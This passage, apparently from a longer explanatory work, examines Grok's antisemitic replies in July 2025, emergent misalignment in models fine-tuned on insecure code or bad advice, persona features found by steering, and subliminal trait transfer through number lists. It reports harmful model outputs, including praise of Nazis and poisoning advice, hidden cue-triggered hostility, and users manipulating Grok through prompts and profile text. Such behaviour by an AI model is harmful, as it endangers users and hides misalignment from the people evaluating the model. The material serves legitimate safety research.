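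However, these results can't be used to divide the blame among the three lines. In the table, deleting the lines one at a time prevents 34, 30 and 26 of the 40 replies, which adds up to 90. The total exceeds 40 because the lines work together. One antisemitic reply may depend on all three, so no share of it can be assigned to any single line.

Deleting one line at a time can also miss a cause. If either of two lines were enough to produce the replies, deleting only one would not stop them, and the tester might wrongly conclude that neither was a cause. To rule this out, a tester has to try combinations. Testing 11 lines one at a time takes 12 versions of the instructions, including the full set, but there are 2,048 possible combinations. xAI said that after deleting the whole set, it simulated the posts and threads that had caused the problem and confirmed that it was gone, but it did not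 say which combinations it tried.

### Why those lines led to antisemitism

None of the three lines mentions Jews, Hitler or race. A person told to be blunt, match the tone of a conversation and sound human might swear more or make rude jokes about politicians. xAI's experiment indicates that the lines changed Grok's behaviour, but not why it changed in this direction. In July, Grok repeated the myth that Jews control Hollywood, which NBC News found it had criticised before that month's updates. But it had already cast doubt on the Holocaust in May.

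The most likely explanation involves the training data. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, pointed out in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models are first trained on unfiltered text from the internet. He doubted that they precisely understand their system prompts, since they are still predicting the next word. People who boast online of offending the politically correct sometimes post antisemitic comments too. A model trained on enough of their posts could have learned to associate the two, and an instruction to write like such a person could then lead it to produce antisemitic comments as well. Models sometimes make connections that their developers never intended. For example, one trained on insecure code became hostile on other subjects.

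This is a reasonable guess, but nobody outside xAI can check it. xAI has trained Grok partly on posts from X. Solomon Messing of New York University, who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget that those posts might have become more hateful as the platform moderated less. He added that it was hard to say without knowing what was in the training data.

Deleting the instructions stopped the replies, but the model could still write them. CNN journalists later told Grok 4 to adopt a white nationalist tone, and it complied, according to Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt ‘White Nationalist Tone’ During Experiment*. They repeated the test over several days, until Grok stopped complying.

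The surrounding posts also influenced Grok's replies. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and October 2025. Software flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%, as toxic. The researchers read these and found that Grok had usually been playing a character at a user's request or copying a user's hostile tone, which fits xAI's account of the line about tone. But the software found no attacks on people's identity, even though the period includes 8 July. X had been deleting Grok's worst posts, and the researchers warned that their collection might therefore lack them. The findings cover Grok's ordinary rudeness and probably leave out the posts that most need explaining.

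xAI could have separated the influences by testing every combination of them. It could have given the old and new instructions to Grok 3 and to a model with different training data, each in friendly and hostile threads, and compared the eight results. If antisemitic replies appeared only when Grok 3, the old instructions and a hostile thread were combined, it would make no sense to attribute a percentage of the effect to the training data, just as it makes no sense to say how much of a fire came from the match and how much from the oxygen.

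### Posts from before the update

The most serious objection to xAI's account is that an update made late on 7 July cannot have caused earlier posts. MS NOW dates the reply about Jewish executives in Hollywood to the weekend of 5 and 6 July, and The Daily Dot also mentions strange posts from 5 July. The update could have made an existing problem worse, which would fit the worse posts on 8 July, but then xAI explained only the worst part of what happened.

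The published prompt is an obvious possible cause of the earlier posts. PolitiFact reported that over that weekend xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. The full line required such claims to be well substantiated. Fortune dated the change to Monday 7 July, so the order of events is slightly uncertain. xAI removed the line on 8 July but attributed the posts to the outdated instructions instead.

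Messing doubted that the "politically incorrect" line was responsible. He thought a change in training was more likely, because a developer would normally train a model not to produce hate speech, and relying on a prompt instead would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He said this before xAI published its explanation, so he was not judging the three lines it later blamed. His argument is still relevant to the weekend's posts. Musk had announced an improved Grok on 4 July without saying exactly what had changed.

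In its own later test, The New York Times gave Grok a series of its old published prompts and asked it the same 41 political questions under each, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. The 11 July prompt moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. On social questions such as abortion, the answers leaned left under every prompt. This is good evidence that prompts alone can change some of Grok's politics, but not all. However, the reporters used survey questions without the hostile threads on X, so the test does not settle what caused the antisemitic posts.

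xAI put the permission to be politically incorrect back on 15 July, and no outbreak on the scale of 8 July followed that summer. This suggests that the line was not enough by itself. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Grok 4 had replaced Grok 3. Its prompt, which *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces, also ordered it to reject any "inappropriate or vulgar" earlier posts by Grok that it came across.

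Outsiders can no longer repeat the experiment on the original model. xAI withdrew Grok 3 from its service for developers on 15 May 2026, according to a notice reproduced by Willison, a programmer who writes about language models.

### Grok after July 2025

When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet, found jokes about its predecessor's nickname, "MechaHitler", and gave that as its answer. xAI changed the prompt and described the problem in a statement that Willison quoted on 15 July. The cause was easier to find this time because a tester could read the same search results as the model.

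Grok also came last when the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested how well six leading models recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist material. In more than 25,000 chats between August and October 2025, Grok scored 21 out of 100, while Claude came first with 80, according to Babel's *Дослідження*. Grok's low score means that it often failed to object when testers supplied such material, not that it produced it unprompted.

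In March 2026, Sky News reported that X was investigating racist posts that Grok had written in response to users' requests. Reuters could not immediately verify the video Sky had posted (*X investigating "racist and offensive" posts generated by Grok AI chatbot*, 2026). IBTimes UK reported that users found in August 2026 that they could make Grok post offensive messages by putting text in their profiles. As with Tay's "repeat after me", users had put words into a chatbot's output through input its makers had failed to guard.

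Grok also continued to echo its users' politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested several chatbots by having simulated users reveal their views on abortion and then ask about gun control. Only Grok shifted its answers on guns to match the political side the user had taken on abortion. The audit also found that Grok's behaviour had changed between Grok 3, tested in February 2026, and Grok 4.3, tested in July. Outsiders could not determine whether xAI intended the change or whether it was a side effect of other training.

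## A language model trained on insecure code that became hostile on other subjects

xAI said it stopped Grok's antisemitic replies by deleting some instructions from the model's input. In early 2025, researchers at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, came across hostile behaviour that came from training instead. They fine-tuned language models to write computer code with security flaws, and some of the models then praised Nazis, recommended enslaving humans and suggested dangerous cures for boredom. The training examples contained nothing about Nazis, slavery or boredom.

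Jan Betley and colleagues reported this in February 2025, and a version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They called the effect emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour outside that task.

### Six thousand answers with a hidden flaw

The team had been studying how well language models can describe themselves, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). In an earlier experiment, they had trained models to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. The models then described their decisions as "bold", although the training examples never used words like "risk".

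Next, the team collected 6,000 examples of insecure code. Each paired a request, such as writing a function that copies a file, with an answer containing a vulnerability. In an example from *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the function copies the file and then lets every user of the computer change the copy. None of the examples labelled the code as insecure.

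The team used these examples to fine-tune GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that then powered most versions of ChatGPT. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, and rated that code's security at 15 out of 100. Asked to rate its own alignment, it answered 40. The researchers wondered whether this score might be accurate. Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist who is married to Betley, suggested asking for a napalm recipe, but the model refused to give one. The hostility appeared only when they asked ordinary questions. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, the model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. Betley called the result "a totally accidental finding".

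The researchers sampled many answers to each question and used another language model to grade them. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

Neither percentage measures how often the model would be hostile to ordinary users, because both depend on which questions the researchers asked. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reported that models with the same score on the eight questions can misbehave in different ways elsewhere.

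The effect also varies between models. The older and smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave misaligned answers less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked for code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a consistent effect in only two of 12 open-source models, and larger models were generally more affected. In most cases, stopping the fine-tuning early avoided the problem and kept over 90% of the model's performance on the trained task. Insecure code is a fairly weak cause of misalignment. Researchers at Imperial College London got malicious answers 40% of the time from models they fine-tuned on bad medical or financial advice.

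### The same code with a different request

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on two other sets of examples, to find out what it was about the insecure code that mattered. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe all three:

| Training set | What the user asks for | What the answer contains | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
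| Insecure | Working code | Insecure code | About 20% on the eight questions |
| Secure | Working code | Secure code | Almost none |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | Almost none |

The secure set shows that fine-tuning on code does not cause hostility by itself. The educational set is more informative because its answers are identical to those in the insecure set. If flawed code were enough to make a model hostile, the educational set would have done so too. The sets differ in their requests, so the assistant in the insecure set gives someone harmful code without telling them, while the assistant in the educational set gives a teacher the code the teacher asked for. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational examples make sense without assuming that the assistant has bad intentions.

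A reviewer who read only the answers in the two training sets could not have told which set was harmful. A reviewer who also read the requests could have seen that the assistant was wronging its users, but would still have had little reason to expect the trained model to praise Nazis.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation of why a stated reason makes such a difference. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned to do both. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

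The instruction already made the model likely to respond in Spanish, so training had little error to correct there. The capitals were still unlikely, so training had to change the weights to produce them.

The same method worked on insecure code. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example, and the trained model gave far fewer misaligned answers when tested without it. A similar instruction that mentioned writing code but not the errors in it did not have this effect. The requests in the educational set probably work the same way, by making the insecure code unsurprising.

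### Hostility that needs a cue

Training on the educational set can still produce misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on it, then put the usual questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class, which resembled the training requests. About 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none when they asked the same questions plainly. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers either way, and GPT-4o trained on the educational set reached only 0.3%. The stated educational reason had therefore kept the hostility out of GPT-4.1's ordinary conversations without removing it.

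Other remedies had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, the figure rose to 22.3%.

The cue does not have to involve code. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A company that tested this model with the standard questions would find nothing wrong, just as testing on held-out photos of cows on grass would not reveal that a model identifies cows by the ground.

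One cue, taken from Grok, was a prompt that included two of the lines xAI had blamed, about not fearing to offend the politically correct and reflecting the tone of a post. Dubiński and colleagues tested it on GPT-4.1 models that they had trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. These models gave misaligned answers especially often under that prompt, but the original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not. This is some evidence that such lines cause harm in combination with what a model has learned. It doesn't show what Grok had learned, and the test used the standard questions instead of hostile threads on X.

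### A character learned before the fine-tuning

A model could learn different things from the 6,000 examples. It could learn a habit of putting flaws in code, or it could learn to behave like someone who harms people who ask for help. Both fit every example, but only the second would change how the model answers a bored user.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) argued that the second explanation is closer to what happened. It proposed that a model learns to represent many kinds of character, or personas, during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, and that fine-tuning on insecure code then strengthens a bad one. Strengthening a persona the model already represents may be easier than building a new habit, and it makes insecure code more likely, which is what training rewards. But the persona comes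 with other behaviour, which the model starts to show too.

They first tested whether the effect was limited to code. They generated wrong answers on eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each. All eight versions became broadly misaligned, while versions trained on correct answers to the same questions did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

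To find the character, they had to look inside the model. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Weights stay the same from one input to the next, but activations change with the text. A single activation rarely means much, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a small number of recurring patterns. Each pattern is called a feature, and this autoencoder had 2.1 million of them. The search had four steps:

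1. Run the original GPT-4o and its misaligned versions on the same 44 test questions, and record how active each feature is.
2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning.
3. Add each of these features to the original model's activations, or subtract it from those of a misaligned model, and see whether the answers change.
4. Take the ten features with the strongest effects and read the texts that activate them most.

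The third step is called steering. It leaves the weights alone and changes the activations in one layer while the model is answering:

new activations = old activations + (strength × feature)

A positive strength increases the feature and a negative one suppresses it.

### Increasing and suppressing the character

One feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", had a stronger effect than the rest. It was most active on quotations from morally questionable people. OpenAI's published examples quote a Nazi war criminal, a villain in fan fiction and a man boasting about a system for seducing women. Increasing the feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, although nobody had trained that model on bad code or bad advice.

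Suppressing the feature in the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. This is the more important result, because a villainous feature might produce villainous answers even if fine-tuning had worked in a completely different way. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that suppression almost completely removed the misalignment caused by insecure code, but was less successful with a model trained on bad legal information. The feature therefore seems to account for most of the misalignment in the insecure-code model and only part of it in others. Steering is also crude, since some of the steered answers were incoherent or stopped abruptly. The researchers limited its strength to keep incoherent answers to 10% or fewer.

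The researchers also trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out a chain of thought before answering, using reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers or insecure code. It became misaligned too, even though a reward score carries far less information than thousands of written examples. In its chain of thought, it sometimes described itself as "AntiGPT" or said it had a "bad boy" persona. A model's written reasoning may not be faithful to the computation behind its answer, but here it agrees with what the researchers found in GPT-4o's activations.

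A model can also lose most of its hostility and still write insecure code. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code again, this time on secure code, and about 120 examples reduced misaligned answers to roughly zero. A similar number of correct answers about health reduced them to 0.5%, but this version was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining may not remove the hostility completely, since Dubiński and colleagues found that cues could still trigger some hostility after 10,000 examples of good behaviour, though in only about 0.4% of answers.

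Anthropic's work on persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues published in July 2025, approached the problem from the other end. OpenAI's researchers started with a misbehaving model and looked for features that had changed. Chen and colleagues started with a named trait, such as evil, sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) or a tendency to make things up. They had a model produce answers that showed the trait and answers that avoided it, then subtracted one average from the other:

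persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Adding the vector for evil made the models' answers malicious. When a model had picked up a trait in fine-tuning, subtracting that trait's vector weakened the trait but could also make the model worse at other tasks. Adding the vector during fine-tuning worked better than subtracting it afterwards. This resembles putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples. Because the trait is already present, training does less to build it into the weights.

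### More than one villain

The model's behavior involved more than a single evil character. Several of the ten features that Wang and colleagues found concerned sarcasm and satire, including one that activated on long passages of deliberately terrible advice. Increasing the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, whereas increasing a sarcasm feature did increase them. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention wanting control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

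Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on unusual tastes in art, music and literature, and the result is harder for the theory to explain. The model learned, for example, to say it liked out-of-tune recorder solos. Such answers are harmless, yet the model became somewhat misaligned, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggested that these answers still move a model away from its usual helpful character. If so, examples of merely odd behaviour may sometimes be enough to make a model hostile. Betley and colleagues had found a similar effect with lists of numbers that included 666 and 1488, a neo-Nazi code, though those numbers have sinister associations.

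*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four models whose weights are public. Increasing single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and suppressing them brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers then looked for the source of the characters by searching a million web documents for text that activated the features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

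This makes fiction a plausible source, but the researchers would have to train a model without those stories to show that fiction was the cause. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a related experiment on four models with different pretraining data. One had filtered data and another had extra material intended to encourage good behaviour, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. A model can learn about villains from many kinds of text, so removing one kind may not help much.

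### What researchers expected

Before publishing, Betley's team showed AI researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the admiration for Hitler and the hostility towards humans.

This task was easier than forecasting unaided, because the answer was on the list. Someone who had never imagined that training on insecure code could lead a model to praise Hitler could still read the idea there and find it plausible. Most of these specialists did not find it plausible, so the surprise is hard to blame on a few careless developers.

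After the hostility was discovered, OpenAI proposed a rule of thumb for predicting how such training affects a model's other behavior, which is to ask what sort of person would be good at the task in the training data and how that person might behave elsewhere. The rule works reasonably well for code that secretly harms its user. It works less well for bad car advice, since most people who give it are merely ignorant and aren't usually criminals. Few people would expect someone to be hostile because they like the recorder. After seeing almost any result, one can imagine a person who fits it, so the rule needs testing on results that nobody has seen yet. In 2026, several groups tried to replace it with measurements.

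### Estimating the spread from a trained model

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues report the most regular pattern found so far. They fine-tuned five models from different families on unsafe advice in one domain, such as medicine, then measured how often each gave unsafe advice in that domain and in others, such as do-it-yourself. They repeated this while varying the amount of data, the training time and other settings.

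Some models gave much more unsafe advice than others. But for each pair of domains, the results fell close to a single line once the researchers had transformed the percentages:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained domain)

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 16% becomes −1. The intercept α sets the height of the line and the slope β sets how quickly behaviour in the new domain changes with behaviour in the trained one. The table below uses an invented α of −0.5 and two invented slopes.

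| Unsafe answers in the trained domain | In the new domain, slope 0.8 | In the new domain, slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 62% | 46% |

Most of the usual training settings moved a model along its line without changing the slope. Gentler training reduced unsafe advice in other domains, but mainly because the model also learned less in the trained domain. Changing only the last few layers of the network did lower the slope for unsafe advice. As the table shows, a lower slope limits the spread to other domains once a model has learned the behaviour well, but not necessarily before then.

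For transfer from medical to do-it-yourself advice, the line accounted for 97% of the variation between models and settings. Results were harder to predict for a model left out of the calculation. The median score, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. One model, OLMo-3-7B, had a slope of only 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

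A developer cannot use this method to predict the effects of a set of examples before training on it, because the calculation starts with how the trained model behaves in the trained domain. The method can save the developer from testing every other domain. But it only works for a new domain if somebody has measured how earlier models behave there, and in early 2025 nobody was measuring how often training on insecure code led models to praise Nazis.

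The toxic persona feature can give an earlier warning, though this warning also comes only after some training. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. The model began to give misaligned answers when between 25% and 75% of the examples were bad, depending on the subject. The feature was already noticeably more active at 5%, when the ordinary test still found no misaligned answers.

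Wang and colleagues had found the toxic persona feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned, so they also tried a search that ignored the test questions and compared activations only on the training examples. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the 100 whose activations rose most. Someone could read through 100 features and flag the one for war criminals as worrying, but Wang and colleagues did not know whether they could have identified the harmful features without a test that had already revealed the harm.

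### Forecasts made before training

A forecast is more useful before training, when a developer can still change the examples. Chen and colleagues tried to make such a forecast with persona vectors. They compared the answers in a training set with the answers the model would normally give to the same questions, and measured how much further the training answers lay in the direction of a trait. Larger differences correlated with larger changes in the trait after fine-tuning. A developer using this method has to choose the traits in advance, and might not think to measure a trait such as evil when checking coding examples.

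In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts on a much wider range of behaviour. They took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. For each of 49 of these values, they trained separate versions of four models to follow that value alone. They then put each version in situations where two values conflicted, which showed how training on one value had changed the model's support for the others.

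The score is the change divided by the largest change possible in that direction. If a model acts honestly in 60% of the relevant conflicts before training on a different value and in 70% afterward, it has gained 10 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the score is 0.25. If honest actions fell to 30% instead, it would have lost 30 of a possible 60 points, and the score would be −0.5.

The researchers then tried to predict these scores without using the trained models. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted the actual effect, with a correlation of 0.05 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The best methods that compared the model's activations on answers supporting or opposing each value reached 0.45.

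This is a real forecast, and it explains some of the experts' trouble, because people reason about values from their descriptions, which turned out to be a poor guide to how values affect each other in training. But a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the differences unexplained and is far below the 0.89 that a measure of similarity could have reached in this test. The study also concerned values that a company might want its model to have, so it doesn't show whether the method would have caught the insecure code.

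A different kind of forecast concerns the circumstances in which a learned behaviour will appear. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned 120 models on one of four behaviours, including flattery, cheating on coding tests and mentioning goblins, which had spread between ChatGPT's personalities in real use. Each model had one of 15 system prompts during training, from "You are a helpful assistant" to more peculiar characters. The researchers then measured how far the behaviour stayed with its prompt:

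narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

A model that mentions goblins in 90% of answers under its training prompt and 30% under the others has a narrowness of 60 points.

Before any fine-tuning, the researchers measured how much each prompt changed the model's activations compared with its default prompt. The larger the change, the more a behaviour later trained under that prompt stayed confined to it, with a correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. The researchers also trained a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default, then taught it flattery under the same prompt. The flattery spread much more widely than it did without the first step, and its narrowness fell from 26 points to 5.6.

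This fits the original experiment fairly well. Betley's model learned to write insecure code as an assistant answering ordinary requests, so the change could easily affect its default character. The educational requests gave the same code a special context, and in GPT-4.1 some of the hostility stayed within that context. However, Zhao and colleagues did not test insecure code, and their forecast is about where a behaviour will appear, so it would not have predicted that a model trained on one kind of harm would produce another.

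*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) comes closer to that question. It found that a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This could help a developer decide which questions to worry about, but only among those already in the test set.

### The same examples and a different starting point

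Even a good forecast of how training on a set of examples will affect a model may hold only for the model used to make it. Wen and colleagues studied checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining. They mainly used OLMo3, whose developers have released its data and checkpoints. They fine-tuned different checkpoints on the same insecure code and measured how much this changed the probability each gave to misaligned answers. Some checkpoints became more misaligned, and others became slightly safer. The direction of the change switched repeatedly over the course of pretraining, even in results averaged over four runs.

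Other abilities appeared and disappeared in the same way. In one test, the model saw three arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4, and one that does the subtraction answers 8. On tests of this kind, the largest OLMo3 model scored 81% after reading 2.17 trillion tokens (pieces of words), 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on standard tests were steady throughout, so a developer watching only those would have missed these changes.

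Wen and colleagues conjecture that the internal representations that the spread depends on may break down and recover during pretraining. If a checkpoint had no working connection between insecure code and a bad character, fine-tuning on the code would have nothing to strengthen. They did not look for the toxic persona or a similar feature in each checkpoint, which would be the obvious test.

These results seem to conflict with *Alignment Pretraining*, in which all four models became misaligned whatever their pretraining data. But those models had finished their training and learned from bad advice, which generally has a stronger effect than insecure code. Wen and colleagues used unfinished models, and the later training that turns such a model into a chatbot might even out the differences.

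Later training does not remove all the differences between checkpoints. Wen and colleagues gave two OLMo3 checkpoints the same later training, including some on safety, then tried to get harmful answers by writing the first few words of each answer themselves. The checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens resisted 53% of the time, and the one from 4.9 trillion only 21%. They had identified the better checkpoint beforehand with tests that take little compute, like the one with the sums. Nobody has yet shown that such tests can also identify the checkpoints that insecure code would make hostile.

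## Number lists that pass on a preference nobody can see in them

A reviewer who read the insecure code closely could have seen the security flaws. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, including Jan Betley and Anna Sztyber-Betley from the insecure-code team, described training data in which a reviewer would have found nothing wrong. After they fine-tuned a language model on lists of numbers, it began to name the owl as its favourite animal. They called it subliminal learning when a model acquires a trait from training data that seem unrelated to that trait. *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

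### A teacher and a student

The experiment needs two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, used these steps, which largely follow those of Cloud's team:

1. Give the teacher a system prompt telling it that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time.
2. Ask it to continue lists of numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
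3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and the separators between them.
4. Fine-tune the student on the remaining replies, without the system prompt.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

In the owl experiment, which used versions of GPT-4.1, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time. According to Hughes's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (2026), students of a neutral teacher did so 12% of the time. MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026) gives the same 12% as the rate without the training. The comparison with a neutral teacher is more informative because it rules out the possibility that training on number lists makes a model name owls whichever model wrote the lists.

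Harmful traits also passed on. When the team fine-tuned the teacher model to behave harmfully, some student models went on to encourage violence or crime, even though the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from the lists.

Two controls reported in DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ eğitiminde "bulaşı" sorunu* make it unlikely that the lists contained a code for "owl" that people had missed. The trait did not pass to a student built on a different base model, or when the researchers put the teacher's outputs in the student's input instead of training on them. A code that any capable model could read should have worked in both cases.

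Other researchers have since found the same effect. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed it in the public model Qwen2.5-7B, though the effect sizes differed somewhat from the original. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found it in models that also process images, though its strength varied with the animal and the model.

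### Why copying the numbers changes the preference

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains how this can happen. It applies when the teacher and student start with the same weights and training then changes the teacher's weights slightly. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, whatever the inputs are, then:

student's change · teacher's change ≥ 0

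The dot means multiplying each weight's change in the student by the same weight's change in the teacher, then adding up the results. A positive total means the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction, and a total of zero means the outputs contained no information about how the teacher had changed.

In a simplified example, a teacher model and a student model each start with two weights equal to 1. The first weight alone determines how much a model favours owls, and the number the model writes is the sum of the two. Training raises the teacher's first weight to 3, so the teacher now writes 4 instead of 2. Training the student to write 4 raises both of its weights to 2, because both affect the sum equally. The student now favours owls more than it did, although its only training data was the number 4. The weights changed by 1 and 1 in the student and by 2 and 0 in the teacher.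 Multiplying the two models' changes for each weight and adding the results gives 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2.

A student that starts with weights of 4 and 2 writes 6, so training it to write 4 lowers the weights to 3 and 1. The same example makes this student favour owls less.

The numbers can pass on a preference for owls without describing owls. They differ from the numbers the student would have written only because the teacher has changed, so training the student to match them copies part of that change. The two models must start from the same weights, because in a large network that started from different random weights, the weight in the same position usually has a different function.

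*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only the student's first training step, whereas real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens in later steps, using a small network for recognising handwritten digits with ten outputs for the digits and three that meant nothing. They trained the teacher on digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. The student had never trained on a digit, but it identified 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

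On about 78% of steps, the student's update also pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed only that part of each update, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that many small changes in the teacher's direction caused the transfer, at least in a network of this size.

Noise can even be better than real images for this purpose. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) argue that noise activates every part of the network, while structured images activate only some of it, so the teacher's outputs on noise reveal more of what changed.

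### The effect in language models

The theorem also doesn't fully explain the owl experiment, because a system prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's numbers then built a similar pattern into the student.

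They tested this in both the teacher and the students. When they removed the pattern from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. When they reversed a trained student's change along the corresponding pattern, more than half of the preference disappeared. They could also predict fairly well which of 16 animal preferences would transfer. If adding an animal's pattern to the original model did not make it name that animal, as with raccoons and frogs, training on the numbers did not either.

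The pattern also depends on the model. Adding a pattern from the model OLMo to its own activations made it better at predicting numbers from an OLMo teacher, but worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same preference.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. Researchers often fine-tune a model by training a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. A setting called the rank limits how complicated the adapter's changes can be. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, the effect disappeared.

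The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student trained under Qwen's default prompt named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when tested with that prompt. Without a system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. This fits the public language models they studied, and Blank and colleagues also saw preferences transfer only with adapters. But the digit-recognising students had no adapters. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the GPT-4.1 results depended on them. Because the effect is fragile, accidental transfer is less likely but also easy to miss, since a tester who changes the system prompt may see nothing.

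### What a reader of the data cannot know

A reviewer who read all 10,000 lists in a training set like this one would find no mention of owls. To predict what the student model would learn from them, she would need to know how the lists differ from what the student would have written, and which weights training will change to remove the difference. Both depend on the student's starting weights, so the same lists could give a preference for owls to one model but not to another.

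With the cows and camels, a reviewer could at least think to look for a photo of a cow on sand. She has no such starting point with the number lists, however carefully she reads them, because half of what she needs is in another file.

She could still ask where the lists came from. If a company knows that a badly behaved model generated some data, it can avoid training a copy of that model on it. This protects the company only from models whose bad behaviour it already knows about.

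### Estimating what one example did

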